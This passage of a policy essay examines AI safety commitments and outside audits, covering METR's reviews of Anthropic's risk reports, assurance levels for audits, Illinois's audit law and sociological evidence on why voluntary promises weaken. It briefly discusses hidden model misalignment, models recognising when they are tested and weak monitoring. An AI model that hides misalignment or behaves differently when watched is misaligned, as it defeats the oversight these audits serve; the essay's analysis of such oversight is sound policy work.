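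Those voluntary promises can still matter. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework required it to protect Astra even during internal use, and that it paused work that did not meet the new safeguards. SB 53 may also apply to such promises indirectly, because it bans any misleading statement a company makes about managing catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy could therefore break the law.

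Gallagher wants independent experts to write minimum standards, as they do for company accounts. She also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers the law's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best rules. California could improve the law without settling that dispute by requiring each company to publish, with every model, the result for each of its own danger thresholds and the safeguards that result triggered. Companies would still choose the thresholds, but outsiders could see which ones a model had crossed.

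## Outside reviews with access to company information

SB 53 relies on companies to report their own results and does not require an outside audit. Some AI companies have still let outsiders read internal documents. In several cases the reviewer was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and agreed with the company's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

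### What Anthropic claimed

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published one of its regular risk reports on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic also claims that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour in general. It expects little harm from any missed misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It also expects its safeguards to prevent most catastrophes, though it calls this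 only "somewhat likely" for a model with hidden, general misalignment. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

Four things support the claim about hidden, general misalignment: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Anthropic thinks each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

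That reasoning is sound only if the four supports don't share a weakness. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% suspicion of hidden misalignment, and a clean test result is four times as likely from a sound model as from a misaligned one. One clean result lowers the suspicion to about 6%, and a second, independent one lowers it to about 1.5%. If the second test has exactly the same blind spot as the first, the suspicion stays at about 6%. Anthropic admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Such a blind spot could undermine both its tests of current models and its experience with earlier ones.

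### What METR saw and concluded

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the review, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

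Even an unused veto makes a published review weaker evidence, because readers cannot know whether the company would have blocked a harsher review. This review was harsh enough to suggest that Anthropic wasn't using its veto to avoid criticism.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

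A company whose models are too weak to cause a catastrophe may become dangerous with its next model, even if nothing else changes. A low risk rating based on proven safeguards would hold up longer than one based on weak models. METR published its review more than three months after the period it covered, and by then Anthropic had already released successors to the models in the report. The review therefore gives little reassurance about those successors.

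The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version, however carefully, would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. The public now knows METR's opinion of the monitoring but still can't examine the examples behind it.

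### Two other differences that access revealed

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI speeds up its own research, showing what the company left out of the public one. In public, Anthropic called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

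The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but omitted the uncertainty. The omission matters because Anthropic's February policy had set its threshold for automated research at two years of progress in one year. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

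The other example is a mistake in a survey. For its February report, Anthropic asked staff how they used its models, and cited their answers as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in that report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since shown that the model could not do the research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR published both its original review and an updated one, which is good practice because readers can see what the company first submitted and how much it had to correct.

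### Anthropic's response and the new terms

Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to the October review. Five days before the review, it published its main public statement about outside reviewers, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It argued that it cannot publish all safety-relevant information, because some would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators should examine what it withholds and share reasoned conclusions.

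Under the new terms, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms fix the two main limits on the October review, its narrow access and the veto, but don't address METR's criticism that Anthropic's argument was too weak.

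METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks after the announcement, and its reviewers had much more access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other AI developers. The October reviewers had seen much less and their review could have been blocked entirely, but it was published uncut, so giving reviewers more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence.

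METR negotiated one useful protection, the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had similarly told readers that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. Such statements can't replace the evidence, but they show readers how much they are taking on trust.

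### How much assurance each kind of audit gives

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that make such reviews easier to compare. Each higher level rules out more ways for the auditor to be wrong.

At limited assurance, auditors take the company's word for most things. They can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and obvious contradictions between policies and other documents. At moderate assurance, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves over several months, so they can catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results. They still assume that the company is not deceiving them and that what they sampled is typical.

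A high-assurance audit would catch most concealment, including undisclosed large training runs. Brundage and colleagues think governments may need very high assurance to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderate one $1 million or more. High and very high assurance could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would take only 0.2% of yearly revenue from the smallest company that has to publish a framework under SB 53, so cost is a weak excuse for refusing a moderate audit. They hoped that high assurance would be possible in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

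METR's October review doesn't fit neatly into any assurance level. The reviewers read an internal safety argument, which is typical of moderate assurance. But they based the review on that document alone, and even a limited audit includes tests of the model. The November assessment was closer to moderate assurance because METR saw extensive internal data.

### Applying the levels to one promise

Wang and colleagues gave Google a point for a general statement like "we restrict access to model weights" when they scored the White House commitments. The table applies the four levels to this promise.

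| Level | Evidence the auditor would need | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | The written access policy; a signed statement from the head of security; an interview about who approves access | The company has a policy, and nothing the auditor saw contradicts it |
| Moderate | The list of people with access, compared with their jobs; a sample of access logs; records of past incidents; interviews with staff in several departments | Only approved people opened the weights in the places and months sampled |
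| High | An inventory of every copy, checked against records of computing use; continuous access logs; freedom to inspect any system | The company very probably knows where every copy is and who has opened it |
| Very high | Logs that nobody can alter undetected; checks of the hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Even a company that was trying to hide a copy would very probably have failed |

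The step from moderate to high matters a lot for this promise because a thief needs only one badly protected copy. Suppose a company keeps a model's weights in 50 places, two of which have weak controls. An auditor who inspects ten places at random has a 64% chance of missing both. A complete inventory would show the auditor where to look, but the company's inventory may omit copies it has forgotten, so the auditor would also compare it with records of computing use.

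An audit cannot make a vague promise stricter, whatever level of assurance the auditor gives. A company with 5,000 employees can give 3,000 of them access and still say that access is "restricted". Before the audit starts, someone has to decide how many people may have access, for what reasons and for how long. Otherwise even a very thorough auditor can only confirm that the company follows a rule that may be too loose.

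### Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The timing of the audits and the requirement for independence are therefore settled, but there is much less agreement about what qualifies someone to audit an AI company or what standard to use. When Brundage and colleagues wrote their proposal, rules for how companies should work with outside assessors were still at an early stage. The proposal recommended an accreditation scheme for auditors and an oversight body like the one for auditors of US public companies. Illinois needs these gaps filled before 2028, or two companies could pass audits of very different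 quality.

The standard that auditors use will probably matter even more. If they check a company only against its own safety framework, a company that promised little would pass easily. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies against regulations and the industry's best practices as well. That would be fairer to companies with demanding frameworks, but someone would have to define best practice in a field that changes every few months.

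Annual audits also leave long gaps. Anthropic released a major set of models in June 2026 and their successors in September, so an audit completed in May would have covered neither. Brundage and colleagues think a yearly or half-yearly review suits things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. They would add a review after each major release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change daily.

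### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who reports bad news. The best evidence that this matters comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

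AI audits could copy the random assignment and the central fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two experts may reasonably disagree about whether a model is misaligned. Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the company to pay auditors only at the two highest levels, but they call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. At lower levels they rely on disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. The experiment suggests that separating payment from the company is worth doing much sooner.

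A reviewer's independence depends on more than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at an audited company would normally have to step aside.

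METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties have not made it timid. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, while METR has only the access Anthropic gives it. A legal mandate would help, but it wouldn't guarantee access. Pentagon officials, for example, refused to let their own inspector general see a tracking tool.

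### Too few auditors, and too many secrets

Six people cannot examine every system at a company the size of Anthropic, and other companies need auditors too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists in subjects such as biology and computer security. Strict independence rules could worsen the shortage of auditors at first, because some of the people who best understand these models recently worked for the companies that build them. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have useful experience but also stand to benefit from demand for audits.

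Companies' concerns about confidentiality are easier to address, at least between the company and the auditor. When one firm considers buying another, a "clean team" may study confidential records without taking part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors of AI companies could similarly work on monitored computers at the company's offices. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as auditing standards already allow. This would remove much of the benefit of hiding bad results.

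The public is harder to convince when it can't see the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled ways to measure the risk. Cotra therefore recommends that outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge whether they did a good job and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly investigators. Cotra works at METR, which published its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic six weeks later.

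Her argument is strongest for broad judgements, such as whether catastrophic risk is low, because experts can interpret the same evidence differently. It matters less for simple facts. For example, if an auditor with full access reports that 40 people can open a model's weights, the public does not need their names.

### When approval is mistaken for safety

People can easily read more into a favourable review than the reviewers intended. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR had questioned the report's methods in its October review but affirmed that risk is low. The heading is accurate, but a busy reader may remember only the second half and assume that METR approved Anthropic's safety work as a whole.

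The October review covered only the section on misalignment. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had processed 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, until April 2026, without the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build such weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this failure, but METR's agreement that the risk from misalignment was low does not cover it.

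Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list its scope, its assumptions and the changes that would make it out of date. For the October review, this might be one sentence, such as "This review covers only misalignment, in models up to 15 July 2026, is based on the company's internal report, and will no longer be valid once a more capable model is in use." A company that quotes the favourable conclusion should have to include that sentence.

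## Why harm-reduction commitments weaken

Some of the commitments in these cases weakened while their text stayed the same. Others weakened because someone in charge rewrote the text or withdrew the funding. Sociologists have studied the first pattern since the 1970s. They call it "decoupling", meaning a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does, or between what it does and the result it wants. Their theories help an auditor because each one predicts different evidence.

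### Five explanations from sociology

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that schools, hospitals and government agencies adopt the offices and procedures that society considers proper, whether or not these help with the work. Doing so gives them legitimacy, which brings money and support. But general rules often fit daily work badly, so organisations keep the formal structure and let their staff work differently. To protect this arrangement, they set vague goals, avoid data on results and keep inspections to a minimum. Hospitals, for example, concentrate on treating patients and try to ignore figures on how many they cure.

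Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, because staff usually act in good faith and work hard to keep things running. Outsiders such as accreditors often prefer not to look too closely. Their theory predicts that organisations will adopt similar policies, practise them very differently and resist measurement. The Pentagon refused to measure the effect of its civilian-harm plan and to show its inspector general the tracking tool, which fits the theory well.

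The second explanation is that organisations can do what they promised without getting the intended result. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends. They consider it more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice, because organisations face growing pressure to do what their policies say. When nobody knows whether an activity works, Bromley and Powell expect organisations to add internal bureaucracy, reform constantly and shift resources away from their main goal.

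Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both gaps in interviews with the leaders of 200 randomly chosen non-profits around San Francisco. Of the 200 non-profits, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some lacked the will or the ability to carry out their plan, while others made planning routine without connecting it to their main purpose. A tracking cell has the second problem if it keeps processing reports while civilian deaths rise.

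Lauren Edelman argues that vague laws leave the organisations they regulate to decide what compliance means. Her 1992 article, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, applies this to employers under the US Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that courts then deferred to the symbolic structures employers had created, so employers helped to define the law that was meant to restrain them. California's SB 53 fits this pattern so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate and mostly looser framework for it. It is not yet known whether courts or regulators will defer to these frameworks.

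Seven astronauts died after NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan described how engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they came to accept a little more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". It predicts that a standard will weaken through small exceptions, each reasonable compared with the last, without anyone deciding to lower it. Outsiders can seldom confirm this without internal records. Anthropic's eleven months of contractor chats without weapons filters might be an example, but only if staff knew about the gap and got used to it.

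The last of the five theories comes from Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997). As Bromley and colleagues explain it, auditing can spread through an organisation while having little to do with the organisation's main goals. One sign is a new internal unit that deals with auditors. Employees may supply whatever information the audit requires even when this makes their work worse. The theory predicts that organisations will improve what an auditor can easily check and little else. For example, the Pentagon's Joint Staff copied standard terms for certainty into its manuals, which is easy to check, but didn't say how certain a commander must be. Auditors can cause this behaviour themselves by choosing a bad indicator.

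### Competition, new leaders and thin support

Rivals play little part in the five theories. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that AI companies would discard their scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce returns, so even a company that starts out caring about safety must behave like the others to keep its funding. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave a similar reason for dropping the promise to pause, telling TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

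But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Constant pressure cannot explain why a promise broke when it did. Something must also have made the promise harder to keep, such as a rival catching up or a model approaching a danger threshold.

If a change of leadership is the cause, many parts of a programme would weaken suddenly and at the same time, soon after the new leader arrives. If the programme depends on a few posts or one budget line, it would collapse quickly when those people leave or the money stops. This dependence explains how quickly a commitment fails better than it explains why anyone let it fail, so there is usually another cause as well.

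### Evidence from the chemical industry

The best evidence on voluntary promises comes from industries where outsiders can measure the harm. American chemical companies created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Public approval of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained over 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no company for falling short. AI companies' safety frameworks are similar in that each company sets its own thresholds and largely judges itself.

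King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used reports that factories must send to the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with an estimate of what a facility of its size and type would normally emit.

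Members polluted more than similar companies in 1990 and improved no faster afterwards. In some of the models they improved more slowly, but this difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, and they warned against relying on it. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the study, so a member could have truthfully reported a large improvement after joining, even though non-members had improved at least as much.

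The trade association's current figures also don't show how much its programme has reduced pollution. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (American Chemistry Council, 2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but it gives no figures for comparable non-members.

Later studies reached different conclusions depending on the harm they measured. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that chose to join and those that didn't. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase offset more than three years of the average decline.

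In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a fall of about 15% from the same starting rate. Both estimates suggest a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

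One plausible reason a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion immediately hurts the company responsible and the rest of the industry, while routine emissions attract less attention. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did less damage to other firms after the industry set up a self-regulatory body. The industry therefore had a strong interest in preventing accidents, probably much stronger than its interest in cutting emissions that few people noticed. AI companies may likewise work harder to prevent a public scandal than to fix a weak test that outsiders cannot see.

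### Does outside checking make promises work?

The industry responded to its critics by adding outside checks. In 2002 it told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, members also had to get outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants before and after this change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

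Another programme, ISO 14001, did better. This international standard requires a facility to set up a system for managing its environmental effects, usually with outside audits. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined about 3,700 US facilities and concluded that certified ones complied better with government regulations than they would have without certification. They suspected that the audits discouraged deliberate violations and the management systems prevented accidental ones, but had no direct evidence of either.

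Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with the US Clean Air Act, which the government already enforced, whereas the Responsible Care codes set no emission targets for a certifier to check. Outside audits may help when the standard is clear and someone can punish violations, but they may do little when a company only has to show that it has a system.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) supports this explanation. The study covered US industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003 and found that companies were more likely to keep their promises when regulators monitored them closely. They were also more likely to do so when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through, so voluntary promises are least reliable from the companies that most need to improve.

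King and Lenox cite research crediting the nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body with reducing the risk of accidents. That body could take its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Illinois's planned audits of AI companies will probably achieve more if auditors can report bad results to an official who can act on them.

### Comparing the causes across the cases

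To test the explanations, the table lists what changed shortly before each commitment weakened. It leaves out the recent outside reviews of Anthropic because they have not run long enough to weaken. The action plan and Anthropic's pause have two rows each because both slipped gradually before weakening suddenly.

| Commitment | Date | Measured slip | What changed just before | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
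| NATO tracking cell, Kabul | 2008 | By 2018: smaller team and a backlog | A new mission had replaced ISAF; the cell had lost its link to commanders | Practice without the result; thin support |
| Pentagon's yearly casualty report | 2017 law | 2018: first report omits required figures | Nothing obvious | Symbolic compliance |
| Civilian-harm action plan: delays | August 2022 | August 2023: the Center has 7 of 30 planned staff | Slow hiring | Lack of capacity |
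| Civilian-harm action plan: cuts | August 2022 | Early 2025: commands give up staff | New defence secretary | Leadership; thin support |
| Pentagon AI principles | February 2020 | January 2026: strategy redefines "responsible AI" | New defence secretary a year earlier | Leadership; competition |
| Google's pledge not to build weapons | 2018 | February 2025: pledge removed | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had loosened their rules | Competition |
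| White House commitments | July 2023 | July 2024: reviewers find weak evidence | Unknown, because nobody recorded a baseline | Cannot tell |
| OpenAI's computing promise | July 2023 | May 2024: safety team disbanded | The team's two leaders left | Several fit |
| Google's model reports | July 2023 | March 2025: launch without a model card | Launch of its most capable model | Competition or gradual acceptance |
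| Anthropic's pause: testing rules | 2023 | 2024: late tests, then longer intervals | Staff found the schedule rushed | Gradual acceptance, or a fair correction |
| Anthropic's pause: main promise | 2023 | February 2026: promise withdrawn | A model had become hard to place below a threshold | Competition |
| OpenAI's risk tiers | May 2026 | By July 2026: no tiers in the GPT-5.6 card | OpenAI had made this its legal framework | Symbolic compliance |

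An event that came before a commitment weakened did not necessarily cause the weakening. A change in leadership is the best-supported cause, because the Pentagon cuts came within weeks of Hegseth's arrival and internal memos record the proposals. Competition is a likely cause at the AI companies, and some of their leaders say so, but it is also a flattering excuse because it puts part of the blame on rivals.

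At least three explanations fit OpenAI's computing promise equally well. The company may have made the promise mainly for its reputation, it may have meant to keep it but then needed the chips to compete, or the work may have depended too much on two people. An auditor could distinguish between these explanations using the team's requests for computing power, with the date and reason for each refusal. Refusals from the first month would suggest that the promise was mostly symbolic, while refusals that began after a rival's launch would point to competition.

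Google's late model card is similarly ambiguous, though Google published its next major card on time. If staff had accepted late reports as normal, outside criticism apparently reversed the habit. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) warn against assuming one motive. They interviewed 359 people inside and around 17 multinational companies and concluded that firms under identical pressure separate policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. The White House scores, for example, cannot show whether a company ignored a promise or its departments never agreed on who should carry it out.

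### Slow failure and open reversal

In a slow failure, deadlines pass and posts stay empty, but the organisation keeps promising to finish and nobody with authority decides to abandon the commitment. In an open reversal, someone withdraws the promise. Auditors can find a slow failure only by measuring the same thing repeatedly, but they may find a reversal by comparing two texts once.

Delays and later cuts to staff and funding both weakened the Pentagon's action plan. Before the cuts, the inspector general's evaluators expected only 10 of the plan's 133 actions to miss the final deadline, so the cuts did far more damage than the delays.

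The plan had earlier problems that a change of leader does not explain, including a gap between policy and practice. Thompson and colleagues point out that the plan also covered security cooperation, meaning US support for other countries' forces. In late 2024, under the administration that had written the plan, two civil society organisations said this part stood in "stark contrast" to almost unconditional military support for Israel.

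The Pentagon's 2025 reversal was also less open than Anthropic's. Hegseth never announced a decision, and the Pentagon's written policy still stands, so anyone comparing texts would have found no change. Anthropic published its new policy and gave reasons, which suggests that its old promise was not purely for show, because a company can easily leave an empty promise in place. The timing also fits another possible explanation, that SB 53 made empty promises riskier to keep, since the law now punishes misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

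### What lasted, and why

The parts of the Pentagon's programme that federal law required survived better than the rest. The Center of Excellence kept nine staff, and Congress still received a report on civilian casualties, though months late. The steering committee, which existed only under the plan, stopped meeting. The law may explain the difference, but it preserved the Center's existence more than its work, much as Edelman's theory would predict. A law that set minimum staffing and annual tasks would be harder to satisfy with an office that has few staff or does little work.

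Some commanders also wanted the work to continue. Karlshoej-Pedersen and colleagues write that militaries have often seen civilian protection as an obstacle to their missions, but that experience in Afghanistan and Iraq suggested the two goals support each other. The commanders' support could not protect the posts from a determined secretary in 2025, but it may have helped later, when the department's policy chief proposed rebuilding the commands' teams.

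Outside groups such as Airwars and the Yemen Data Project kept recording deaths while the official teams shrank, because the Pentagon neither ran nor funded their counts. They preserve evidence that a later commander, court or Congress can use, although they cannot order a change of tactics.

The idea also survived in other militaries. Thompson and colleagues report that Nigeria's air force announced its own civilian-harm action plan in mid-2025 and that Somalia adopted a national policy in April 2026. In 2026 the Dutch defence ministry disclosed that it had offered an apology and compensation to victims of its air strike on a university building in Mosul a decade earlier. The offer is some evidence that the Dutch reforms have changed practice. Nigeria and Somalia have so far produced only a promise and some new structures, which Meyer and Rowan would expect whether or not practice changes.

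### Telling a correction from a retreat

Some revisions are reasonable. AI companies wrote their first frameworks in 2023 about dangers that nobody knew how to measure, so mistakes were likely. Keeping a bad rule can waste effort or give false comfort. Anthropic argued that testing every three months led to rushed work, and a slower, better test could well be safer. If critics treat every change as a betrayal, companies will write promises too vague to need changing.

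An auditor can start by checking when evidence of a flaw in a promise appeared, since it is more convincing if it came before the promise became hard to keep. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests could not establish the safety margin it had promised, 16 months before it withdrew its commitment to pause. That supports its claim to have learned something. But it removed its threshold for automated research two weeks after saying it was becoming hard to conclude that a model fell below it, which looks much more like a retreat.

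An auditor should also check whether the stated reason for a revision justifies the specific change. Unreliable tests are a reason to write better tests, or to be more cautious until they exist, but not to make a pause depend on what rivals do. Only the argument about competition supports that condition, and Anthropic learned little from competition about how dangerous its models were. A single revision can both correct a commitment and weaken it, so the auditor should judge each change separately.

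Next, the auditor can list situations the promise was meant to cover and compare what each version requires in them. For example, if Anthropic were in a close race with a careless rival and its safeguards were not ready, its 2023 policy would normally have required a pause, but its 2026 policy does not. A correction may protect people in a different way, but it should still protect them in most of the listed situations.

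The direction of the changes is weaker evidence. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a rule, a long run of loosening would be suspicious. In the earlier comparison of Anthropic's policies, the rules became looser on five of six subjects and stricter on one. If both directions were equally likely, at least five of six would loosen about 11% of the time, so this result alone proves little. The six changes were also neither independent nor randomly chosen, and a company that initially promised too much would loosen more rules than it tightened.

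By these tests, the Pentagon's cuts were a retreat. The proposals to abolish the Center came within weeks of a new secretary's arrival, no published study had found the programme ineffective, and nothing replaced it. The Army's claim that the programme was redundant might have justified a correction if the department had tested it, for example by withdrawing the teams from two commands and comparing how many mistakes those commands and the others made.

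A sincere correction can also fail. The chemical industry made Responsible Care stricter by requiring outside certification, but researchers found no effect on pollution or accidents. Auditors should therefore measure the outcome again after a revision, even one that critics welcomed.

Organisations could make these judgements easier by stating, when they make a promise, what evidence would lead them to change it. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly does this by setting conditions for adjusting its requirements in response to a rival. The framework would be more convincing if OpenAI also had to publish its evidence that the conditions were met and let someone outside the company check it before the adjusted requirements took effect.
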